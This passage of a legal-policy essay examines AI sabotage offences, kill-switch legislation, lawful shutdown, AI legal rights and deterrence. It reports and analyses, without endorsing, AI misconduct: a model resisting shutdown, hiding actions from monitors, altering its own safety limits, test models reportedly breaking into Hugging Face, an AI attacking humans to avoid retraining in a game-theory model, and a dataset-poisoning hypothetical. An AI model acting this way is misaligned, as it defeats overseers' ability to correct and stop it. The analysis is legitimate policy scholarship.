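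Legislators could avoid criminalising protesters and whistleblowers by regulating data centres instead. The sponsor of Michigan's bill on operational technology also introduced a bill, described in MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5849* (2026), that would require certain data centres to adopt security measures and would penalise companies through civil sanctions. The bill would not punish people who attack a data centre.

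A state that still wanted a criminal offence could make it much narrower than ALEC's. The offence could apply to anyone who damages, alters or disables an AI system or the equipment it runs on, without authority and with intent to impair the system. The longest sentences could be reserved for people who cause or intend serious harm. The owner of the model, as well as the owner of the building, would have to give permission. The protester would then fall under the ordinary law on obstruction, and the whistleblower under the law on confidential information. But the offence would still cover an engineer who disabled a model against orders because she thought it was about to hurt someone.

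## Who may lawfully switch an AI system off?

Even a narrow sabotage offence could criminalise an engineer who stops a model she thinks is dangerous, yet safety law increasingly requires that someone be able to stop one. European rules call for a stop function on some AI systems, and a bill before the US Congress would make large AI companies keep the means to shut their models down. A law that simply banned disabling AI would expose people who follow such rules to prosecution, so a sabotage law has to specify who may switch a system off and when.

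### Laws that keep humans in control

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The halt must be safe because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, for example if it makes a crane drop its load.

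Anyone whose job is to switch an AI system off has permission to do it, so ordinary computer-crime law wouldn't apply to them, but a badly drafted sabotage offence might. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems aren't yet in force, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reported that month, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

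Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is more general. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* includes the principle that AI must not replace human authority. The law also forbids "exploiting or appropriating" AI systems to break other laws, according to LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026*. This ban would apply to someone who hijacked a company's chatbot to commit fraud. The principle about human authority is less useful in a dispute over a shutdown, because it doesn't specify which human has the authority.

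In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of "data centres, or AI systems used or deployed by a data centre" in an emergency (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the emergency as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The option to shut down only the AI system is important because closing a whole data centre to stop one model would also cut off any bank or hospital that rents computers there.

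Oregon is instead focusing on the AI that the state itself buys. In September 2026, its governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for that AI, including possible kill switches for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but they had started work on it earlier. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

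In that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company has to meet three conditions before the duties apply:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar channel.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

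These limits would exclude most start-ups, and the bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year by regulation, so the figures in the bill could change.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. The bill recognises four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

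- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission

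After determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement.

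A company ordered to stop a model would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so deleting the weights to hide what had gone wrong would be illegal. Preserving them also makes a mistaken shutdown much easier to undo.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order would have no expiry date.

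The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

All of these penalties fall on companies. Suppose an engineer thinks a lawful shutdown order is a mistake and secretly breaks the mechanism that would carry it out. She has caused a covered incident, so the department can give orders to her employer, but the bill sets no punishment for her. Prosecutors would have to use the CFAA's intentional damage offence. If the model had blocked the shutdown, there might be nobody to prosecute.

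The bill probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill exempts red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and "other structured testing". The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment", and that the models had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test.

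The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. At an October conference where Lieu also spoke, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said developers should have a kill switch in place. But in December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress on which ideas a final law would include.

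### Should one department hold the switch?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the government probably couldn't use a mandatory kill switch quickly enough and could easily misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls such a switch over information systems "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because people feared it would restrict free speech.

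The Hugging Face attack supports his point about speed. OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible five days after Hugging Face's announcement. A shutdown order has to name a company, and the department couldn't have named the right one until someone knew whose models they were. The power looks more useful against a system that keeps causing harm for weeks, or against a company that knows about the harm and refuses to act.

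The risk of abuse depends largely on the fourth kind of incident, loss of control. Unintended conduct counts as an incident under the bill only if it causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but a loss of control counts even if it causes no harm. Chatbots often do things their developers didn't intend, so a Secretary who disliked a company's politics could probably find an example. The proportionality rule should prevent a full shutdown over something trivial, but the company would have to stop its model first and argue afterwards that the order was disproportionate. Requiring another department's consent and giving each order an expiry date would reduce this danger without slowing the first response much.

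Thierer also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and that Chinese developers would ignore the American rules. The first worry applies to almost any safety standard. The second is a reason to doubt that the bill could stop a dangerous foreign model, but American models might still need an off switch.

CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the kill switch to a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, and researchers soon found a serious flaw in it. The comparison is weak for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can already turn them off and the bill lets officials give orders without giving them access to the system. The comparison is stronger for software that runs on a customer's machines,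 where a remote off switch would give hackers a new target.

A sudden shutdown could also cause damage if banks or power grids relied on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders. It does suggest moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would often be safer than cutting them off.

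Even without new legislation, federal agencies have some power to stop AI systems. The CFAA doesn't prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so an agent who disabled a criminal's AI system under a court order wouldn't violate it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that the Commerce Department issued export controls in June 2026 that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Neither route includes a public test for when the government may turn off a lawful company's product.

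### The owner

An owner may switch off its own system, but it isn't always clear who can make that decision on the owner's behalf. A company's board, head of security and on-duty engineer may disagree, so a written record of who may change a model should also name who may order an emergency stop.

A developer that turns off a hospital's model without warning may have to compensate the hospital, and could face more serious legal consequences if a patient dies. It would be unfair to punish a company for obeying a government order, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no clause protecting a company that does so from its customers' claims. However, contracts often excuse a supplier when the law has prevented it from performing.

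### The vendor

A vendor's legal position depends on where the software runs. If an AI company hosts the model and stops serving one customer, it is changing what its own computers do, and the customer's main remedy is to sue for breach of contract. If the software runs on the customer's machines and the vendor sends a hidden command to disable it, the vendor is damaging someone else's computers. A clause in the contract could authorise that command. Without one, the vendor's conduct would be much like that of Davis Lu, whose kill switch locked out his employer's staff.

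In early 2026 this question came up in a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The procurement statute defines that risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, secretly add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

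Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations if it disapproved of them. Anthropic told the court that it could not do this once the military was running the model. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the label while the case continued, and scorned the idea that disagreeing with the government makes a company a potential saboteur. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar label issued under a different statute.

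The judge's view fits the distinction between refusing work and damaging something that exists. A supplier that says in advance what it won't do leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere. If Anthropic had agreed to the department's terms and then quietly disabled Claude during an operation, that would have been much closer to sabotage, whatever its reasons. The department's worry was still sensible, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether a supplier can turn off their equipment.

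Foreign customers have the same worry about Washington. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Secretary of State had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want to run American AI agents under the bill. The US government has treated a vendor's power to stop a model as a military risk, while some members of Congress want to require a similar power. Both could be right, since the department wants its own systems to keep working and the bill is meant for systems that are out of control. But a vendor would need to know which rule applied to a military model that started disobeying its operators.

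### The bystander

A person with no authority over a system may still believe he has to stop it. His best argument is necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse.

American courts rarely accept the necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit considered protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to protest US policy in El Salvador. The court said defendants must show that they chose the lesser evil, that they acted to prevent imminent harm, that they reasonably expected their act to prevent it, and that they had no legal alternative. It also ruled out the defence for protesters who break a law other than the one they are protesting against. In 2001, the Supreme Court said it was an open question whether the defence exists for federal crimes when no statute provides for it.

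Suppose a hospital visitor sees an AI-controlled pump giving a patient dose after dose of a drug. The patient is turning blue and no nurse answers, so the visitor unplugs the pump. He meets all four requirements, and it's hard to imagine anyone prosecuting him.

Suppose a campaigner breaks into an AI company and halts the training of a model that he thinks could kill everyone within a few years. He could call prominent witnesses in his defence. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Their testimony might persuade a jury that his fear was reasonable and that the harm, if it came, would be far worse than a ruined training run.

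He would still probably lose. A danger several years away isn't imminent, and he has legal alternatives, such as lobbying Congress, which is already considering a kill switch. He also couldn't reasonably expect to prevent the harm, because the company would restart the system from a saved copy and its competitors would carry on. He could reply that by the time the danger is imminent it will be too late to stop it, and that the law's idea of imminence suits fires and floods better than AI. That is a serious argument for changing public policy, but accepting it as a criminal defence would let anyone with a frightening enough theory decide for everyone else whether an AI system should keep running.

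The engineer from the opening example falls between these two cases. Suppose an AI agent she is watching begins sending dangerous commands to a water plant's pumps. Her supervisor tells her to leave it running, and she stops it anyway. The harm is minutes away, and her act prevents it directly. The prosecution would ask why she didn't call the plant, and the answer might depend on how many minutes she had. Her position would be stronger if she only paused the agent, because deleting its weights would not protect the people drinking the water any further.

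English law treats physical and digital acts differently. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property if he honestly believes that other property needs immediate protection and that his methods are reasonable. In 2008 a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted on the chimney of a coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth and used this defence, arguing that they were protecting property from climate change. That verdict binds no other court, but it shows that a jury may accept a more distant harm than an American judge would. The Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent clause. Someone who smashed a server to protect a building could therefore have a statutory defence that he would lack if he had shut the server down over the internet.

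A new sabotage offence could settle the engineer's case by exempting anyone who stops a system because they reasonably believe it is about to cause death, serious injury or major damage. The exemption could apply only if they had no time to reach someone with authority, did no more damage than they needed to, and reported what they did straight away. A saboteur could try to abuse it, but one who destroyed the backups or told nobody would have to explain why. The exemption wouldn't cover the campaigner, and it shouldn't cover people who switch off a hospital's system because they distrust AI in general.

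### Should an AI have a right not to be turned off?

So far the law has protected AI systems for the sake of their owners and users. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider whether future systems should have legal rights of their own. They mean systems that can plan and act over long periods in pursuit of goals that people don't share. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with human safety, not the AI's welfare.

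They treat the relationship between humans and such an AI as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or attack. Humans attack by switching the AI off or retraining it to pursue different goals, and the AI attacks by taking power from humans or destroying them. Each side does best if it alone attacks and worst if it alone is attacked, and both prefer leaving each other alone to attacking each other. Only this ranking matters, so the numbers below are illustrative. The humans' payoff is listed first.

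| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI, so both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

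Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be turned off would not solve the problem. It would burden humans and give them nothing in return, so they would be tempted to ignore or repeal it once it became inconvenient, and the AI would know this. Even if courts enforced the right perfectly, it would restrain only the humans. In the table, the AI would still get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace.

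One proposal is to give AI systems the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI that could be sure of being paid might design medicines for a drug company and spend the money on its own goals. Both sides would gain from each deal and would lose all future deals if they fought. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side gains by attacking a partner it expects to stay peaceful. Trade doesn't remove the danger, though. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by waiting, so each needs some confidence that the other wants peace.

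The argument depends on humans having something to sell. If an AI could do everything more cheaply itself, trade might be worth little to it, and if it became much stronger than humans, it would also lose less by attacking. Property rights could make this worse, because an AI could use its earnings to buy computers, hire people and prepare for a conflict it expects to win. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has limits, and it seems most useful for systems that are capable enough to be dangerous but still need human cooperation.

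The proposal would also require a large change in the law. A contract is no use to an AI if no court will hear its claim, and some American states have already ruled out such claims. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying legal personhood to AI, and Utah passed one in 2024 that forbids government bodies, including courts, from recognising it. Legislators could repeal these laws, but an AI deciding whether to trust humans would have reason to consider them.

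Economic rights wouldn't necessarily make shutdown illegal. A company can own property and sue, yet its shareholders can dissolve it and a court can wind it up. A legislature could give an AI the right to be paid while still letting the government stop it in an emergency, perhaps with a duty to preserve its weights, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bargain would then be worth less to the AI, because it would be trading with people who could turn it off. But if the legislature gave up the emergency power, it would be relying entirely on the game having the payoffs Salib and Goldstein expect.

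## Could a ban be enforced, and would it deter?

A sabotage law with sensible exemptions would still deter few people who expected to get away with it. Investigators and prosecutors must complete several steps in turn, and failure at any of them usually means no conviction. Official figures on computer crime suggest that most cases end long before sentencing.

### From the act to the sentence

Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly changes 300 examples in the private dataset used to train a model to write code. The model then leaves the same security hole in every login page it writes. In principle, this is a strong case under the CFAA's intentional damage offence, because the engineer corrupted a dataset the company already owned.

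To enforce a ban, someone must first notice the sabotage. A fire in a server room sets off an alarm, but a model trained on a corrupted dataset can still write login pages that work, and the company's tests may check only that they work. The security hole might not be discovered until a year later, when criminals use it to break into a customer's website. By then the company may have deleted the records of who edited the dataset.

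Even then, the 300 examples may look like a mistake. A careless contractor could have copied them from a bad textbook. Investigators would be suspicious if one account had added them all in an hour at night, but a patient saboteur would spread them over several months and imitate an error that programmers often make.

The company's records may show which account was used but not who used it. The engineer could claim that a colleague used his unlocked laptop or that an intruder stole his password, and prosecutors would need other evidence, such as building entry records, to rule this out. A short list of suspects isn't always enough. Belgian investigators never publicly identified who drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in 2014, although few people could have reached it. An outsider is harder to find if he connects through computers in several countries, because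 police may need help from each country before its records are deleted.

Enforcement also depends on the company telling the police, and it may have reasons not to besides embarrassment in front of customers. The engineer's lawyers might ask to inspect the dataset and the model, which the company has spent years keeping from competitors. A judge can restrict who sees such evidence, but the company might still prefer to dismiss the engineer quietly. Companies that do go public may not name a culprit, as when xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its Grok chatbot's instructions in May 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't necessarily help, because its reporting duty covers only sabotage of a shutdown order.

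If the company does report him, prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he meant to cause damage. Davis Lu made this easy by giving his programs incriminating names. An engineer who wrote nothing down and made no suspicious searches might escape conviction even if everyone in the office thought he was guilty.

Finally, prosecutors have to get the defendant to court. If he has flown home to a country that doesn't extradite its own citizens, they may have to wait for him to travel somewhere else. Even if they convict him, his sentence may be far below the maximum. Michael Thomas's prison sentence, for example, was the four months he had already served.

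### How many cases reach court

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives figures for offences under the Computer Misuse Act. A national bureau reviews reports of these offences and refers those with a promising lead to local police forces.

| Computer Misuse Act cases, year to March 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to police forces | 2,202 |
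| Cases closed, with any outcome | 4,667 |
| Cases closed because police identified no suspect | 3,190 |
| Cases closed with a charge or summons | 61 |

Police identified no suspect in 68% of the cases they closed, and charged or summonsed someone in 1.3%. There was one charge for roughly every 900 recorded offences. The year before, there were 147 charges and fewer recorded offences.

These figures don't follow one group of cases from start to finish. Police closed more cases than they received because many dated from earlier years. The Metropolitan Police's figures were incomplete, and the Home Office expects to revise them upwards. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) explains that newer figures aren't available because the police are changing reporting systems.

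Many victims never contact the police. ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimated from a household survey that there were about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse, more than 12 times the number recorded. The survey leaves out businesses, so it doesn't measure how often AI companies don't report incidents.

The figures probably understate the chance of a charge in an AI case. ONS attributes much of the rise in recorded offences to hacked email and social media accounts, and police would surely take more interest in the destruction of a billion-dollar model. But the charge rate for physical damage was still much higher. Police had charged or summonsed someone for 4.7% of the criminal damage and arson offences recorded that year, excluding those involving a firearm. Statisticians calculate the two rates differently, so the gap is only approximate, but someone who burns down a data centre seems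 much more likely to face a charge than someone who hacks into it.

Court figures are somewhat higher. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces an answer in which the Solicitor General, Ellie Reeves, said that 992 offences under the Act had reached a first court hearing in the five years to March 2025, including 197 in the final year. One defendant can face several offences. National agencies also lead some investigations, and their cases may not appear in the police figures.

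Federal prosecutors in the United States also bring few cases. The U.S. Courts category for computer fraud, which may not match the CFAA exactly, contains 69 defendants in the year to September 2021, 38 in 2024 and 88 in 2025. A separate U.S. Courts table shows that courts finished the cases of 33 defendants in 2025 and convicted 19 of them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) uses a broader count that includes anyone who used hacking to commit a federal crime. It found 525 such people sentenced between the fiscal years 2014 and 2021, with no more than 81 in any year.

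Because there are few prosecutions, a would-be saboteur has rarely heard of anyone going to prison for this kind of crime. The small number doesn't prove that most offenders escape, since nobody knows how many offenders there were. None of these statistics separates attacks on AI systems from attacks on other computers.

### What the White House changed

Executive Order 14409 gives priority to attacks that use AI, not to attacks on AI, and it creates no new crimes, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. It provides no money for investigators, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever funds Congress has given them.

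The order's defensive measures may do more against sabotage. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and companies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This could keep some intruders out, but it wouldn't stop an engineer who already has a password.

An earlier order, from March 2026, deals more directly with the steps at which cases fail. Skadden's *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order* (2026) describes a plan for private companies to help trace cybercriminals and disrupt their operations, as well as diplomatic work with other governments. Better tracing would help identify attackers, and foreign cooperation would help arrest them. Skadden notes that few details were available.

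### Is it better to raise the sentence or catch more people?

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on whether the likelihood of punishment or its severity deters people more. He found much more consistent evidence for likelihood, and concluded that the chance of being caught matters most. He found little evidence that making a long sentence longer deters many more people.

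An invented example shows how a low chance of conviction reduces the expected sentence for sabotage. Suppose victims detect half of all attacks, investigators identify the attacker in 40% of those, and courts convict half of the people identified. Out of 100 saboteurs, 50 have their attacks detected, 20 are identified and 10 are convicted. If the sentence is ten years, the expected sentence is 10% of that, or one year.

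A legislature could double the average prison time per saboteur, from one year to two, by raising the sentence to 20 years. Doubling the identification rate from 40% to 80% would have the same effect, because 20 of every 100 saboteurs would then go to prison for ten years each. An offender who calculated the expected years in prison correctly, and cared about nothing else, would be equally deterred by either change.

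Doubling a sentence from ten years to 20 probably wouldn't make it twice as strong a deterrent. Most people care less about things that are further in the future, and the extra ten years don't begin until the first ten are over. If an engineer gives each year of a sentence 10% less weight than the one before, a ten-year sentence feels to him like 6.5 years and a 20-year sentence like 8.8.

Being caught also has consequences that don't depend on the sentence. An engineer whom investigators identify may lose his career even if a jury acquits him. Suppose he dreads that as much as five years in prison. Doubling the identification rate would raise his chance of losing his career from 20% to 40%, but a longer sentence wouldn't change that chance.

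| | Expected sentence | Giving later years less weight | Expected sentence plus loss of career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | 1 year | 0.65 years | 2 years |
| Sentence doubled | 2 years | 0.88 years | 3 years |
| Identification doubled | 2 years | 1.30 years | 4 years |

Longer sentences can still deter. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok studied a California law that imposed 25 years to life for a third felony if the first two were serious. They compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The first group's felony arrest rate was roughly 17 to 20% lower. But these people had already been caught at least twice and knew exactly what sentence the next conviction would bring, whereas a software engineer with no criminal record may not know the maximum sentence for sabotage.

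The closest research to AI sabotage concerns services that knock websites offline for a small fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the timing of police actions with five years of data on such attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. After an FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several services' websites, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. The seizures may partly explain that fall, because they took away the tools. The services' customers are also often teenagers, so the findings may not apply to an AI researcher. Still, the study gives a legislature little reason to expect that a few exemplary sentences would deter much sabotage.

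Most sabotage bills would change only the punishment. A law could instead require AI companies to give each employee a separate account, record every change to a model or dataset, and report serious sabotage to the police. These duties would be costly and tedious, but they would improve the chances of detecting an attack and of identifying and convicting the attacker.

### People who accept the risk

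The calculation is different for someone who thinks an attack is morally necessary. If a man believes that an AI company is about to cause human extinction, he may think stopping it is well worth 10 years in prison. Doubling the sentence to 20 years probably wouldn't change his mind.

Two incidents in April 2026 made this kind of attacker seem less hypothetical. One was the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* describes the other, a few days earlier, in which 13 bullets struck the Indianapolis home of a city-county councillor who had supported a data centre project. Investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers".

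The Counter Extremism Project draws on an analysis, published that month, of how AI could provoke political violence. People may oppose AI because they fear losing their jobs, object to the energy and water data centres use, or worry about mass surveillance. These concerns exist on both the left and the right. Counterterrorism agencies usually look for organisations, money transfers or loyalty to a known ideology. A resident furious about a planning decision might attack a substation without showing any of these signs.

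According to the analysis, attackers are also likely to change targets as security improves. If a company protects its executives and campus, attackers may turn to the substation, the cooling plant or the home of a local official. A special offence that covered only the data centre would miss some of these targets, although ordinary laws on arson and violence would still apply.

This theory describes what might happen but includes no estimate of how often. The Counter Extremism Project acknowledges that two incidents don't amount to a movement. It also cites research by the Soufan Center, which found hundreds of threatening posts online but judged them a small fraction of the discussion about AI.

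Some ideological attackers do care about being caught. Theodore Kaczynski, who hated modern technology, posted or planted bombs for 17 years while taking great care to stay hidden. The prospect of arrest, which would have ended his campaign, affected how he acted but didn't stop him. A penalty may have more effect on people around the attacker. A friend who sympathises with the cause but has a job and children might refuse to lend a car if she could go to prison for it.

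Harsher laws could also make the problem worse if they treated peaceful opponents as extremists, for example by making it a felony to sit in front of a data centre's gate. The Counter Extremism Project warns that treating peaceful opponents as extremists could convince some people that legal protest is pointless. It recommends that police look for evidence of a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and steps towards an attack, and that governments give local residents a real chance to object to new data centres.

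### When the saboteur works for a government

Criminal law works better against a state's recruits than against its own officers. In 2025 a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse linked to aid for Ukraine. He acted for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and police could arrest him because he was in Britain. The threat of a long sentence might discourage other young men from taking a foreign agent's money to start a fire.

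A foreign government's agent is usually out of reach. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks, including NotPetya, malicious software that did enormous damage to companies around the world. None of them has stood trial. The public learned from the charges who was responsible, and travel became risky for the officers, but a government that orders sabotage doesn't expect its officers to face a foreign jury. To deter such a government, other states have to threaten something it values, such as its trade or its own AI projects.

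### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think states should threaten to sabotage one another's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company.

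Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to winning the AI race would frighten its rivals. If it kept control of the system, it might be able to dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone might suffer. The rivals would therefore have good reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and hidden interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A state that expected this response would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

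They also suggest ways to make it more stable. States could make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

For the threat to work, a rival has to discover the project, recognise how dangerous it is and be able to stop it. The state running the project has to believe all this, and that its rivals will leave it alone if it holds back. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could easily misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and measure electricity use, but a breakthrough in how a model learns may not show up in either. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Western observers in early 2025 with a model that seemed to need less computing than they had expected. A government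 could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

A defender of MAIM could reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because a state might hold back even if it saw only a fair chance of an attack. But the attacker is also uncertain about how long sabotage would delay a project. If a government expects a delay of only three months, because the developer has copies of the model in several places, it may decide that sabotage isn't worth risking a war. If it expects the delay to be permanent, it may be tempted to attack early.

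The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, against a project that its owner may describe as medical research. The threat seems most credible against a few data centres too large to hide. It gets weaker if developers learn to train models across many smaller sites.

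### What international law allows

The most extreme threat in this strategy, bombing another country's data centre, would probably be illegal to carry out. Bombing is plainly a use of force, and the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it.

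A state might claim self-defence, but the UN Charter allows this "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but a model that might become dangerous next year would be hard to fit into that rule. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that it would otherwise be used to make weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

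The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many governments and legal experts decide whether a cyberattack counts as force by comparing its effects with those of a physical attack. Switching off a data centre's cooling so that its chips burned might qualify. Secretly adding errors to a training program probably wouldn't, though it might break other rules against interfering in another country's affairs. States disagree about how far those rules go. Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits cyber operations below the level of unlawful intervention, while France has taken a stricter view.

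A state that has suffered an illegal act may respond with measures that would normally be illegal, provided they are proportionate and don't involve force. This exception doesn't obviously apply to AI, because no general rule of international law forbids a country from building a powerful model. If a treaty limited such models and a country broke it, another party to the treaty could more plausibly justify a limited cyber operation to make that country comply.

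The officers involved could still be committing crimes under the law of the country they attacked. The CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised intelligence work protects an American agent only from prosecution under that Act, so it wouldn't protect her if Chinese police arrested her in Shanghai.

### What penalties still do

Even if a prison sentence deters no one else, it keeps the offender away from the systems he might attack. Davis Lu, for example, can't plant code in a new employer's servers while he is in prison. This works best against someone who acts alone and would do it again, and does little against a foreign intelligence service that can quickly recruit somebody else.

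Punishment also expresses public condemnation, which was one of the Home Office's reasons for Britain's new sabotage offence. Condemnation can matter to victims even when a sentence deters nobody. But a legislature that wants only to condemn an act could do so with a lighter penalty than one meant to deter.

The strongest practical argument for a criminal ban is that it lets police act before anything breaks. If planning an attack is a crime, detectives can ask a judge for a search warrant, seize a suspect's computer and arrest him. Seth Pendley's plan to bomb a data centre failed because somebody reported him and the FBI could arrest him for an attempt, even though he may not have cared about the prison sentence he faced.

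A criminal offence also makes it easier to get help from other countries. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a gap in one country's law can protect a saboteur who lives there. Investigators can also use the prospect of a long sentence to persuade an accomplice to give evidence against the person who recruited him.

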